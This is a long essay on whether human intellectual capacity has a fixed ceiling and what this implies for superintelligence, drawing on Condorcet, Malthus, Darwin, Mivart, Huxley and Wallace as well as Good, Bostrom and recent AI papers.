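# Whether human intellectual capacity has a fixed ceiling, and what follows for superintelligence

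## What a ceiling on intellect could mean

Philosophers have long asked whether human intellectual capacity has a limit, and biologists, linguists and computer scientists have since taken up the question. One recurring answer, the argument from development, is that the human mind grew out of animal faculties and can keep growing without a fixed limit. The other, the fixed-nature view, is that the mind, like the hand or the eye, has a specific, unchanging make-up that determines what people can ever think. The Marquis de Condorcet and Thomas Malthus disputed an early form of the question in the 1790s, and Darwin's readers disputed another. The question matters again because several large companies are trying to build machines that match human intelligence, and people disagree about how far beyond human thought such machines could go.

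A ceiling is a level of intellectual ability that a given kind of mind cannot pass, no matter how much time or teaching it gets or what tools it has. It limits capacity, meaning what a mind could come to understand, rather than attainment, meaning what it knows or can do now. A six-year-old who cannot yet read has low attainment but ordinary capacity, so a gap in present knowledge, even an old one, is not yet evidence of a ceiling. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the later debate, has speculated that philosophers make slow progress on their oldest problems because the human cortex is badly suited to the work. He may be right, but progress would look just as slow if the right tools had not been developed yet.

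Wait But Why's *Is there a ceiling on what our brains can understand?* illustrates a real ceiling by imagining a group of chimpanzees who live for a million years. The best human teachers spend that time teaching them quantum mechanics, hoping that they will one day build a particle accelerator by themselves. According to the post, they never will, because a chimpanzee's brain cannot learn anything so complex. The post then reasons that humans, as close relatives of chimpanzees, must have a ceiling too. The argument from development also appeals to our descent from animals, but uses it to argue against a limit.

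### Whose ceiling, and a ceiling on what

"The human mind" can mean one brain, the species as it may evolve, or a whole civilisation with its equipment, and a limit on one may not apply to the others. Similarly, one person cannot carry a grand piano upstairs, but distant descendants might if they evolved to be much stronger, and six ordinary people with straps and a trolley can do it now.

The single brain is the easiest of these to describe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives rough figures: about 100 billion neurons, each firing at most hundreds of times a second, running on about 20 watts inside a skull. Evolution could change all of those numbers, and the result might count as a different kind of mind with a different ceiling.

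Civilisation provides scaffolding, meaning the writing, notation, instruments, computers and institutions that extend what an unaided brain can do. Carlsmith points out that a lone human with no tools or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, but he also holds that human thought still depends centrally on the brain, even in groups and with technology. People dispute whether scaffolding raises the ceiling or only brings us closer to it. Someone who multiplies two seven-digit numbers on paper gets an answer that few could reach in their heads, but an unaided person could do each step.

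That example points to a difference between limits on speed, memory or reliability and limits on what a mind can think at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) illustrates the difference with the abacus, the slide rule and the pocket calculator, which compute faster and more accurately than a person but are not more intelligent. A patient clerk could do everything the calculator does, given enough time, whereas more time would not help the chimpanzees.

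The definition of a ceiling assumes that a mind has all the time and tools it wants, so slowness and forgetfulness do not count as ceilings. In practice they can still limit what a person can understand. No one person could follow a proof with more steps than anyone could read in a lifetime, even if every step were easy. Working memory is harder to classify. Bostrom puts its capacity in humans at four or five chunks of information. If an idea made sense only to a mind that could hold forty parts at once, people could not understand it unless writing the parts down made up for their limited memory. Noam Chomsky and Colin McGinn have argued that some subjects may be beyond human understanding even with unlimited time and tools, a condition McGinn named cognitive closure. David Deutsch replies that people can understand anything that anyone could explain, a property known as universality.

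### Limits on people and limits on any mind

Dogs can hear a dog whistle but people cannot, because human hearing is limited. In noughts and crosses, the limit is in the game itself. Even the best possible player can only draw against an opponent who makes no mistakes, so being cleverer does not help.

Ord (2026) describes limits of this second sort in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He writes that even an optimal reasoner would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. It would still have to run experiments to learn about the world, and it would still lose games in which the other side starts with a decisive advantage. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, adds limits from physics, such as the speed of light, and from logic, such as problems that no computer program can solve. None of these limits depends on being human. When Carlsmith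 writes that human cognitive abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", he means a limit on possible minds, and his claim is compatible with a low ceiling for people.

Some ceilings fall in between and are limits of a particular design. Ord's examples are a perfect silicon chip, which may still fall far short of what physics allows, and a perfect neural network, which may get much less out of the same computing power than some other method would. If progress in machine intelligence stopped at one of these, that would show a limit of the technology, but it would give little evidence about minds in general and none about human minds.

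A limit may also exist even if nobody can specify it, so people are wrong to infer that there is no limit just because none is known. Nobody can name the exact time for the 100 metres that no runner will ever beat, but it does not follow that someone will eventually run it in one second. Malthus made this argument against Condorcet in 1798.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, bases its safety plans partly on an assumption of "no human ceiling", meaning that machine abilities will not stop improving once they match those of the most capable person at a given task. The paper reports an unsuccessful search for any principled argument that they would stop there, but calls that evidence "somewhat anecdotal" and acknowledges that such an argument may exist. The search therefore supports the claim that no limit is known, but not the stronger claim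 that there is none. For the stronger claim, the paper relies on other evidence, chiefly that machines already beat people at particular tasks by methods unlike human ones. Its assumption concerns only machines, so someone could accept it and still think that human intellect has a ceiling, or that it has none.

### Degree and kind

A swimmer with large lungs can stay underwater longer than one with small lungs. This is a difference of degree, because both have the same ability and one has more of it. A fish's advantage over both swimmers is a difference of kind, because its gills let it breathe underwater, an ability the swimmers lack and can't gain through training.

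The distinction between differences in degree and differences in kind is harder to apply to minds than it looks. Wait But Why pictures intelligence as a staircase, with chimpanzees above chickens, humans above chimpanzees, and many more steps above humans. The steps differ in degree, but the post also holds that each species has things it can never grasp, which from below would look much like a difference in kind. The post contrasts the staircase with a view it associates with Deutsch, that the ancestors of humans crossed a line other animals have not crossed, and that nothing beyond that line is permanently out of reach. So people can see only gradual steps between species and still assert a human ceiling, while those who deny one can see a sharp break between humans and other animals.

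Minds also may not fall into a single order. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that intelligence exists on a spectrum with the primatologist Frans de Waal's view that there are different kinds of cognition, which need not form a hierarchy. If de Waal is right, minds can be ranked only on particular abilities, and a mind could have a ceiling in one field and none in another. Carlsmith accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but thinks minds can still be compared, just as a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack even though houses differ in many ways.

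### What superintelligence means

The usual starting point is the statistician I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess what principles later, machine-designed ones would use.

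*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts that Bostrom replaced Good's term with "superintelligence", which he applied to any intellect far better than humanity in all the fields that matter in practice, including scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom. Both definitions compare the performance of machines with that of people, and neither mentions a ceiling. A machine could far outperform people whether or not human capacity has a limit.

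Comparing a superintelligence with humans requires a fixed human baseline, which is hard to set because people perform better with better tools. In the extreme case, Genewein and colleagues note, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. They therefore fix the baseline at tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. By their standard, a superintelligence has to outperform this group and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time.

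Bostrom describes three forms that superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on jobs that divide into parts. Adding people does not always help as much as adding speed. Someone working at ten times the normal pace would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

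A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, even if it is no faster than people at the work they can do. Bostrom explains the idea using the gap between humans and other animals, and gaps among humans. For example, some people whose minds otherwise work normally cannot recognise or hum a simple tune. They lack a particular ability, rather than time or practice. Everyone would similarly lack some of the abilities of a quality superintelligence.

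He also thinks that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two. They therefore have the same indirect reach, though they differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each suits best. If he is right, a great many human-like minds working very fast could produce a mind of higher quality than their own.

### Four combinations

Humans may or may not have a ceiling, and so may minds in general. Four combinations of answers matter for superintelligence.

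If humans have a ceiling and other minds could pass it, a machine might develop a theory that no person could follow, however patiently the machine explained it. Wait But Why compares this to a chimpanzee that sees a skyscraper and cannot grasp that anybody built it, let alone build one itself. People might still use the theory and test its predictions, but they would be relying on something they did not understand. A ceiling on understanding would not obviously stop people from building such a machine. Evolution produced the human brain without understanding anything, and on Good's account, human designers need to build only the first machine in the series.

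If human intellect has no ceiling, a person could learn any idea that a machine could have, and machines would be ahead only in speed, memory and the like. That lead could still be enormous. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. It could explain each result, but its listeners would fall further behind during every explanation. Running many systems at once would have a similar effect. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, and find it hard to argue that this would not amount to superintelligence. They also treat it as an open question whether the superhuman abilities of AI trained on human writing would come solely from speed and memory.

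All minds might instead share a ceiling close to the human level. Some truths would then be out of reach for everyone, starting just past what people can understand, whereas people with no ceiling could understand anything that another mind could. A shared ceiling would rule out quality superintelligence. Machines could still be quick, tireless and numerous, and an intelligence explosion could still make thinking faster and cheaper, but it would soon stop producing deeper thinkers. This position needs a reason why every possible design would reach its limit at about the same point as the human brain. A defender might look for one in the problems themselves, whose difficulty might rise very steeply just beyond present human ability.

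The ceiling shared by all minds could also be very high. All three forms of superintelligence would then be possible, though limited, and an intelligence explosion would follow an S-shaped curve, rising steeply and then flattening. Ord allows that the curve might flatten many orders of magnitude above its starting point. Humans might still be unable to approach that height, because they could have a lower ceiling of their own.

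A human ceiling is not by itself an argument against superintelligence. To conclude that nothing can think a thought because no person can, one has to show that the obstacle lies in the problem, or in the nature of thought, rather than in the human brain. Arguments for a human ceiling tend to locate it in the brain. Carlsmith lists the brain's limits on size, energy, signalling speed, memory and reliability, and concludes that systems without some or all of those limits could very likely reason and learn much better than people do. The more a human ceiling depends on how human brains work, the less reason there is to expect it in a machine that works differently, and the more reason to expect that machine to differ from people in kind. Anyone who denies the human ceiling because people can understand whatever can be explained has to say that even the most powerful machine would differ from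 them only in degree.

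## Condorcet and Malthus on unlimited improvement, 1795–1798

Jean-Jacques Rousseau introduced the word "perfectibility" in his *Discourse on the Origin and Basis of Inequality Among Men* (1755) to name the human power to keep improving. *The Birth of the Idea of Perfectibility* (Vinogradova and Ugleva, 2019) recounts that Rousseau thought this power and the ability to act freely chiefly separated people from animals. He called the power to improve almost unlimited but also blamed it for all human misfortunes, because it drew people out of a peaceful natural state and brought them vices and errors along with discoveries. The word did not have to mean that people could become perfect. Keith Baker, who translated Condorcet's *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (2004), notes that it suggests absolute perfection more strongly in current English than it did in eighteenth-century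 French, and he often writes "betterment" instead.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and politician of the French Revolution, accepted Rousseau's idea without his pessimism. According to the *Editors' Introduction* to another translation, he wrote the *Sketch* (also known in English as *Progress of the Human Mind*) while hiding from the Jacobins, who had condemned him to death. He died in a country prison in 1794, and the book was published the following year. Near the start, he wrote that human perfectibility is "truly indefinite" and that only the lifetime of the Earth limits its progress. He also wrote that people had passed by imperceptible steps from the brute to the savage, and from the savage to Euler and Newton. This is close to the argument from development, and it appeared more than sixty years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*.

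In the tenth and last stage of the *Sketch*, which is about the future, Condorcet names two ways human faculties might improve. People could get better instruments for using the faculties they have, or their natural organisation (their bodily make-up) could improve. He argues for the first and then adds the second.

### More knowledge with the same brain

Condorcet argues that people can keep making discoveries as knowledge grows, even if each person can learn only so much. He is answering the objection that existing knowledge might eventually take up all of people's powers and leave none for new discoveries. In the tenth stage, which an English edition of 1796 heads *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he replies that as facts accumulate, people group them under more general facts and find simpler ways to express them, so the same strength of mind can take in more with the same attention.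 For example, a student who knows that the distance a stone falls grows with the square of the time does not need a notebook full of measured distances.

Condorcet argued that ordinary minds can come to understand truths that once took the best minds great effort. His example was a young man leaving school in the 1790s, who might know more mathematics than Newton had learned or discovered. Condorcet also expected many more people to make discoveries, since even in the most enlightened countries scarcely one talented person in fifty received the necessary education. He hoped for tables that would show at a glance what was hard to explain even in whole books, and for a universal scientific language, like algebra, in which students would learn each sign together with the idea it stood for.

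All of this aids thinking, and Condorcet says explicitly that none of it requires the human intellect to become any stronger. He claims only that there need never be a last discovery, not that people will one day know everything. Even in the study of magnitudes alone, he writes, the unknown part will always be larger than the part people have explored.

The argument works only if simplification keeps pace with discovery. Some facts simplify well, as with the falling stones, but a record of a thousand coin tosses generally has to list all thousand results. If most of the remaining truths about the world were like the coin tosses, or if each new simplification took longer to learn than the last, progress could stall with plenty left to find. Condorcet thought this would not happen because the growth of knowledge that creates the need for better methods also supplies them. The history of the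 sciences supported his view, but it was evidence only that methods had kept pace so far.

### Better bodies and better minds

Condorcet then asks how much more we could hope for if the faculties themselves could improve. He considers it a general law of nature that the organisation of plants and animals can improve or decline, and he applies this law to people. Better medicine, food and housing, and an end to poverty and enormous wealth, would make people healthier and lengthen their lives. Parents might also pass on stronger bodies and sharper senses, as the breeding of domestic animals suggests.

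Finally, Condorcet asks whether the same could be true of intellect. Parents pass on their features and shape, so they might also pass on the part of the body on which understanding depends. Education might improve that part, and children would then inherit the improvement. Biologists no longer think that children inherit improvements their parents gained through education. But intellectual ability could still be partly a matter of the body, and later generations could still have more of it, without this mechanism. Condorcet was more cautious here than elsewhere, putting these ideas mostly as questions and calling them conjectures.

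Condorcet used the length of human life to explain two senses of "indefinite". Life could grow longer for ever while approaching a limit that it never passes, or it could eventually exceed any given length. He thought we were bound to believe that average life would go on lengthening for ever unless some physical upheaval prevented it. But he said we do not know which sense applies to the improvement of the species, or even whether the laws of nature have set a limit.

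Readers can easily miss Condorcet's definition of "indefinite". *The Future Progress of the Human Mind*, a modern set of excerpts, translates the word as "unlimited" and stops just before he defines it.

### Malthus's sheep and carnations

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, replied in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He published the first edition anonymously with J. Johnson of London, who had printed an English translation of the *Sketch* in 1795 as *Outlines of an historical view of the progress of the human mind*. The book is best known for its claim that population tends to grow faster than the food supply, but in chapter 9 Malthus separately attacks the idea that the human body could improve without limit.

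Malthus first argued that there was no trend to extrapolate. Climate, food and habits make some lives longer than others, but this variation is not a steady advance, and he doubted that the natural human lifespan had increased at all since records began. He rejected the reply that the world is still too young for the change to show. He thought that accepting it would put an end to science, because people could then predict anything they liked and excuse the lack of evidence in the same way.

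Malthus's second argument is logical and would apply even if there were a trend. He had heard that some cattle breeders believed they could improve a breed as much as they pleased, since some offspring always have the desired quality to a greater degree than their parents. Breeders of Leicestershire sheep wanted small heads and small legs, and if the maxim were true, they could continue until the heads and legs had almost vanished. Malthus thought this absurd and concluded that there must be a limit, even though nobody can say exactly where it is. He could still name a point beyond that limit, writing that however long the breeding went on, the sheep would never have heads and legs as small as a rat's.

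Malthus makes the same argument about flowers. Gardeners had made carnations larger, and he says it would be presumptuous to claim that anyone had seen the finest possible carnation. But he also says that no gardener would ever grow one the size of a large cabbage. He calls such limits undefined and accuses Condorcet of mistaking an undefined limit for no limit.

Malthus also considers the objection that a giant carnation is impossible only because it would fall over. He agrees that the stalk would give way, but points out that we know this only from experience of how weak carnation stalks are, since a stalk of the same size made of another material could hold up a head as large as a cabbage. Malthus therefore takes the limit to depend on what a particular thing is made of, which people learn by observation. The fixed-nature view treats the mind in much the same way.

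Malthus accepted that selective breeding might make people somewhat bigger, stronger, better-looking and perhaps longer-lived, but he was unsure whether it could pass on intellect. He thought such breeding was unlikely to become widespread, because it would mean forcing celibacy on people judged inferior.

Malthus was only partly fair to Condorcet. He reports both senses of "indefinite", but he describes the first as a constant approach to "an unlimited extent", which hides that this sense includes a limit. The English edition of 1796 is similarly muddled, though a few lines later it clearly describes a limit that the length of life may approach for ever and never surpass. Condorcet had therefore already drawn much of the distinction that Malthus accused him of missing. Malthus's complaint about evidence is a stronger objection, because Condorcet was confident that life would keep lengthening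 and Malthus could find no sign that it had begun to.

The *Essay* was also a reply to William Godwin, the English political philosopher, who shared Condorcet's optimism about reform and the progress of the mind. Five of its chapter titles name Godwin, including one on his conjecture that human life could lengthen indefinitely and one on his supposed error of treating people too much as purely rational beings. As Vinogradova and Ugleva describe, Malthus found it curious that religious sceptics should take such a conjecture seriously, since he thought the resurrection of a spiritual body far more probable than immortality on earth. That objection can persuade only readers who share his religious beliefs, but his argument from the sheep also applies to Godwin's conjecture and doesn't depend on those beliefs.

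### Two flocks

Suppose a flock has legs 30 cm long, and each generation's legs are shorter than the last by a tenth of the remaining distance to 20 cm. The first generation's legs are 29 cm long and the second's are 28.1 cm. After *n* generations, the length in centimetres is 20 + 10 × 0.9ⁿ. The legs get shorter with every generation but never reach 20 cm.

In a second flock, legs shorten by 10/10 cm in the first generation, 10/11 cm in the second, 10/12 cm in the third, and so on. Here too each reduction is smaller than the last, but the total has no bound. The first ten reductions are each more than half a centimetre, so they total more than 5 cm. The next twenty are each more than a quarter of a centimetre, so they also total more than 5 cm. The next forty add more than 5 cm again, as does every later group that is twice the size of the one before.

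| Generation | First flock: leg length (cm) | Second flock: leg length (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| 2 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| 3 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| 5 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
| 50 | 20.05 | 11.7 |

After three generations the flocks differ by about a third of a millimetre, far less than the variation within an ordinary flock. A breeder with only those measurements could not tell which rule applied. Fifty generations would distinguish these two rules but would not show whether the change has a limit, because a third rule could match the second flock that far and then level off at 10 cm. Anyone looking at a rising graph of machine abilities has the same difficulty.

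The two flocks match Condorcet's two senses of "indefinite", with improvement measured as the amount of leg removed. Improvement in the first flock gets ever closer to a limit, while in the second it would eventually pass any amount one could name. But real sheep could not follow the second rule forever, since their legs would disappear after about 180 generations. We know this limit exists because a leg's length cannot fall below zero, not because of the early measurements. Finding out whether an improvement has a limit usually requires knowing something about what is improving, as Malthus did with the carnation's stalk, or pushing the improvement until it stops, as later selection experiments tried to do.

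### How far the reply reaches

Malthus is right that steady improvement does not show that improvement is unlimited, but his argument does not show where any limit lies, or that it is close. A sheep's legs could shrink a great deal and still be longer than a rat's. A safe outer bound is harder to name for intellect, because there is no agreed scale for measuring it. The lack of a trend in lifespan up to 1798 was a reason not to count on one, but it could not rule one out. Average life expectancy in Britain has roughly doubled since then. Much of that gain comes from fewer people dying young, so it does not settle whether the natural span, which both men had in mind, has changed.

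Vinogradova and Ugleva object that Malthus focuses too much on size. A gardener who cannot grow a bigger carnation might still grow one that flowers for longer, or improve the taste of a fruit. They are right that a limit on one quality does not imply a limit on the others, and the same could be true of memory and reasoning. Still, each quality may have its own limit, and the number of qualities that can be improved may be finite.

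The reply also leaves Condorcet's first argument mostly unanswered. Chapter 9 is about bodies, whereas that argument assumed that bodies and brains stay as they are. In chapter 19, Malthus agrees with much of the argument. He thinks people would probably keep adding to human knowledge even over millions of years, but he doubts that the capacity of the mind is increasing. He writes that Socrates, Plato and Aristotle knew less than the philosophers of his own day but do not seem to have had much less intellectual capacity. He also suggests that a mind can perhaps take in only a certain number of impressions. Condorcet could accept this, since his point was that better methods let people learn more from each impression. Malthus's argument about sheep does apply to methods as well, because their past success does not prove that they will always keep pace. But Malthus identified nothing that would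 limit knowledge as the stalk limits the size of a carnation, and he did not claim that knowledge would stop growing.

Malthus thought that people on earth would probably never find completely satisfying answers to metaphysical questions, such as those about the nature of mind, though he believed the effort was good for them. This is consistent with expecting endless discovery. Someone could list even numbers forever without reaching an odd one, and people could likewise keep learning about the subjects their minds can handle without getting any closer to understanding the rest.

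## Whether human reason differs from animal minds in kind, 1844–1967

Malthus discussed how sheep could change while remaining sheep, but some naturalists already suspected that one species could change into another. If so, the human mind developed from something less than human and might one day become something more. Robert Chambers, an Edinburgh publisher, raised that possibility in *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation* (1844), published anonymously. He argued that life had developed by natural law from simple forms up to people, and he asked whether the human race was only the first of the highest type. He suggested that species superior to us in body, feeling and power might still appear and rule over us. He saw nothing improbable in this, and thought a nobler type of humanity might suit the earth once slow changes had made it calmer.

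This does not mean that human ability has no ceiling. A superior species would have a different kind of mind, and it could overtake people even if they had already reached their limit.

Chambers also wrote that the past history of mankind might be "but as a day" compared with what was to come. Part of that hope rested on a racial theory that scientists have since discarded. He thought most of humanity had degenerated from an original type, and he looked forward to Europeans replacing other peoples. His point about time was better supported. Malthus had rejected the idea that the world was too young for improvement to show, but by the 1840s geologists believed that the earth was vastly older than any human record. A few thousand years without visible change in the human mind was therefore much weaker evidence against improvement.

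### Darwin and Romanes on a difference of degree

Natural selection works by small steps, so Charles Darwin needed to show that small steps could lead from an animal's mind to a person's. In *Descent of Man* (1871), he admits that if human mental powers were wholly different in nature from those of animals, nobody could believe they had developed gradually. He also admits that the gap between people and apes is enormous. But he thinks the gap between a lamprey and an ape is wider still, and that animals of every intermediate ability fill it.

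Much of Darwin's evidence consists of stories about animals. At the Zoological Gardens in London he put a live snake in a loosely closed paper bag and left it in the monkeys' cage. One monkey opened the bag a little, looked in and fled. The others then came up one by one for a quick look, apparently as curious as they were frightened. He writes that dogs are jealous when their masters show affection to another creature. Chimpanzees and orang-utans both build platforms to sleep on. This might be instinct, or the two species might reason in similar ways about the same need.

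Darwin's next chapter, *Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals–continued*, calls the moral sense the most important difference between people and animals, but concludes that the difference in mind is "certainly one of degree and not of kind". At the end of the book, he says that because people rose to the top of the living world rather than starting there, they may hope for a still higher destiny in the distant future. He was wise to offer this only as a hope, since their past rise does not show that they can rise further. Ernst Haeckel, his German ally, later used the same descent from animals to make a much bolder argument from development.

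George Romanes, a younger friend of Darwin's, looked to child development for the missing steps between animal and human minds. In *Mental Evolution in Man* (1888) he argued that every adult thinker was once an infant with a mind no more advanced than an animal's, and that nobody can find a break in the growth from one to the other. He began with ideas that form through repeated experience, without words. A water bird lands differently on a pond and on solid ground, so it must in some way classify the two surfaces differently. Toddlers then attach names to such ideas without thinking about the names. One child called a duck "quack" and later used the word for water and other liquids. Romanes thought that full human reasoning starts when children begin to reflect on their words and on themselves. If one mind can develop this far gradually in a few years, a line of ancestors could have done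 so gradually over a much longer time.

But a puppy raised in the same nursery never learns to reflect on words. Someone who believes in a difference of kind can say that the infant had the capacity to reason from birth, and that only what it achieved with that capacity grew gradually. Romanes's argument shows more convincingly that no break is visible than that none exists. It also doesn't support unlimited growth, because children's minds eventually stop developing.

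### Mivart on sensation and thought

St George Mivart, a zoologist and a Catholic, accepted evolution but not Darwin's account of the mind. In his *Review of The Descent of Man* (1871), he grants that if other animals evolved, the human body probably did too. He then divides the work of the nervous system into six kinds of action.

| Kind of action | What happens | Do animals have it, on Mivart's view? |
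|---|---|---|
| Reflex | The body responds without any feeling, as when a paralysed foot pulls away from a tickle | Yes |
| Sensation | A feeling brings about the response | Yes |
| Perception | Sensations lead to noticing an object | Yes |
| Association | Perceptions become linked, so that one calls up another | Yes |
| Self-consciousness | We recognise sensations as our own | No |
| Reason | We ask what our sensations and perceptions are, and why they are | No |

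Mivart argues that two faculties differ in kind, not degree, if a creature can have one in perfection and still lack the other. Ants and bees, in his view, have perfect instincts and no reason. More instinct would not bring them closer to asking why they build, just as sharper hearing does not bring anyone closer to seeing. He accuses Darwin of a mistake in algebra: animals have *a*, people have *a* + *x*, and Darwin notices the shared *a* but forgets the *x*.

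Mivart then looks for simpler explanations of Darwin's stories. Some monkeys had received a live wasp folded in paper. After being stung, they held later packets to their ears before opening them. Mivart answers that the monkeys had come to associate folded paper with a noise and a sting, which requires no reasoning. A retriever had found that she could not carry a dead partridge and a wounded one together without letting the wounded one escape, so she killed the wounded one and brought back both. Darwin considered this imperfect reasoning. Mivart thinks an interruption in her routine revived the instinct to kill, which training had suppressed.

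These replies are fair, because association could account for the wasp and perhaps for the retriever, but they leave open whether the animals also reasoned. Mivart also doubted, with less justification, that a baboon could have bitten off a kitten's claws, as one of Darwin's sources reported. In a later edition Darwin wrote that he had tried it on a kitten nearly five weeks old and could easily seize the claws with his own teeth.

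Mivart has a more ambitious argument from the lack of progress among animals. Intelligence is useful to any creature, and animals have had an immense time to acquire it, so if they had even the beginnings of reason, many of them should have developed it by now. Yet he can't see that an ape is cleverer than a dog or an elephant, and he thinks ant societies are closer to human ones than any ape's is. His argument works only if more intelligence is always worth the extra food and growing time it requires. Some evidence also counts against him. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, noted that the brains of mammals had grown over geological time. Mivart also says that instinct and intellect tend to vary inversely, but Darwin cites research that found no such rule. The insects with the most remarkable instincts are also the most intelligent, and the beaver,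 which has the most remarkable instincts of any mammal, is highly intelligent too.

The strongest version of Mivart's view comes from the philosophy behind it. Aristotle held that a species has an essence, which makes its members what they are and does not come in degrees. One cloth can be whiter than another, but one man is not more a man than another. He thought that plants have the power of nutrition, animals also have sensation, and people also have reason. Medieval Christian philosophers developed this into a doctrine that Huxley sets out, with some impatience, in *Mr. Darwin's Critics* (1871). They held that every natural body consists of matter and a "substantial form", which gives the body its properties. They thought heated water cools down again because its form brings it back. They also believed that the human soul is the form of the human body and the source of all its powers,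 and that God creates each soul out of nothing.

On this view, a creature is either rational or not, just as a shape is either a triangle or not. People can reason well or badly, as triangles can be drawn neatly or crookedly, but they all have the same power to reason. A defender can therefore accept every gradation in cleverness that Darwin finds among people, and every similarity between human and animal bodies, and still say that there was a first creature that could reason, whose parents could not.

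### Huxley's gamekeeper

Thomas Henry Huxley, the biologist who defended Darwin most vigorously, did not know, or pretended not to know, who had written the unsigned review. He remarked that it resembled Mivart's book so closely that Mivart might accuse the reviewer of plagiarism.

Huxley first disputes the division between sensation and thought. He argues that people who remember the smell of musk are thinking of musk, and that the memory is a faint copy of the original sensation. He compares it to an echo, which nobody supposes is wholly different from sound, even though it is not more of the same sound.

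Huxley's main example is a gamekeeper out with a greyhound when a hare runs past. At first the keeper consciously sees something, judges its distance, recognises a hare, wants to catch it and releases the dog. After years of practice he does all this without noticing the steps. Huxley says the keeper is still reasoning, because reasoning consists in registering that things exist, occur together, follow one another, or are alike or unlike. The greyhound also has to judge the distance and recognise the hare, and its nervous system is built much like the keeper's, so Huxley concludes that the dog reasons too, whether or not it is conscious of doing so. He applies the same argument to machines. Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator calculates even though it isn't conscious, and if a machine produced the effects of reason, its lack of consciousness would likewise not be grounds for denying that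 it reasoned.

By this standard, Mivart had conceded the argument when he granted that animals perceive objects and associate them. But Huxley won the point partly by defining reason broadly. Mivart was asking whether a creature can ask what its perceptions are and why it has them, and catching hares does not show that it can. Huxley joked that most country squires and parsons would also lack reason under such a definition, since they would gape if anyone asked them about it. This confuses attainment with capacity, because a squire who has never considered the question could learn to, whereas Mivart claimed that a greyhound could not.

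### Wallace on the unused brain

Wallace agreed with Darwin that people descended from animals, but in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870) he argued that natural selection could not have made the human brain, because it gives a creature only as much ability as it needs to survive alongside its rivals. He put the average brain sizes of apes, "savages" and Europeans in the ratio 10 to 26 to 32. Like most Victorian writers, he ranked peoples by mental level. He claimed that tribes who counted only to three or five used little more intellect than animals did, and that the gap between them and a good mathematician was probably more than a thousand to one. Yet the brains of the two groups differed in size by no more than about six to five. He thought a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for the tribes' way of life, so they had an organ "prepared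 in advance" for civilisation. He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human development, much as breeders guide that of cattle.

Nineteen years later, Wallace added an argument from the uneven spread of talent in *Darwinism Applied to Man* (1889). Traits that matter for survival, such as running speed or keen sight, vary modestly, with most individuals within about 20% of the average. But he guessed that fewer than one person in a hundred had real mathematical ability, and that a first-rate mathematician had at least a hundred times as much of it as an ordinary person. He thought artistic talent was about as rare, and that half of all people had almost no ear for music. He also argued that these gifts did not win wars, since the Greeks had brilliant geometers but beat the Persians through training and patriotism.

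Wallace granted that there was every gradation between counting on one's fingers and Newton's mathematics, but he denied that gradations show a single cause. He pointed out that glaciers had come and gone gradually, yet had shaped valleys in ways that rain and rivers could not, so geologists who assumed that only the familiar causes had operated were wrong.

Huxley answered the first version of the argument with Wallace's own description of how hunters live. A good hunter knows every hill, stream and patch of vegetation for perhaps a hundred miles around, and tracks animals by reasoning that would earn a scientist some reputation if he applied it to other matters. Huxley concluded that such a life needs a large brain. He added that a man who counts well gets more yams when he trades, and that a tribe rewards its storytellers and carvers.

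The first part of this reply matters more because it explains how people could have abilities they never needed. An ability selected for one use can serve others. Fingers that evolved for gripping and making things can also play the piano. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and most people could not read until recently, yet nearly any child can learn to. A hunter who can work out from a few marks where a deer has gone may likewise have much of what a student of geometry needs. Wallace himself gives an example when he says that soldiers from peoples he thought unmusical had learned to play modern European music well in military bands.

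Wallace's figures are also weaker evidence than he thought. He cites examination marks in which top students scored thirty times as much as the weakest, but marks can exaggerate differences in ability. Suppose a school gives a mark each time a pupil clears a bar at 1.5 metres. A pupil who can jump 1.52 metres may get ten marks out of ten while one who can jump 1.48 metres gets none, though their abilities differ by only 4 centimetres. A language with few number words reflects what its speakers have needed to count, so it doesn't show the limits of what they could learn.

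It is still unclear how far the borrowed ability goes. If natural selection gave people only what hunting and gathering required, their ceiling should be not far above those tasks, yet people have plainly gone well beyond it. A general ability explains why, but it could still have limits, just as a hand that can play the piano can't dig like a mole's. Noam Chomsky later argued from biology for a limit on what people can think.

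### A fixed nature and a fixed limit

Aristotle's account of the soul suggests that reason can have a fixed essence without having a fixed limit. He wrote that the soul is in a way all things, since it can take in the form of whatever it perceives or thinks about. If the essence of the intellect is to grasp whatever is intelligible, then a fixed essence does not exclude any subject from human thought. Someone might infer a limit by comparing the mind to the eye, since the eye's structure determines which light people can see, and the mind's nature might likewise determine which truths they can understand. But people can think about colours, sounds and numbers alike, while the eye is confined to what is visible.

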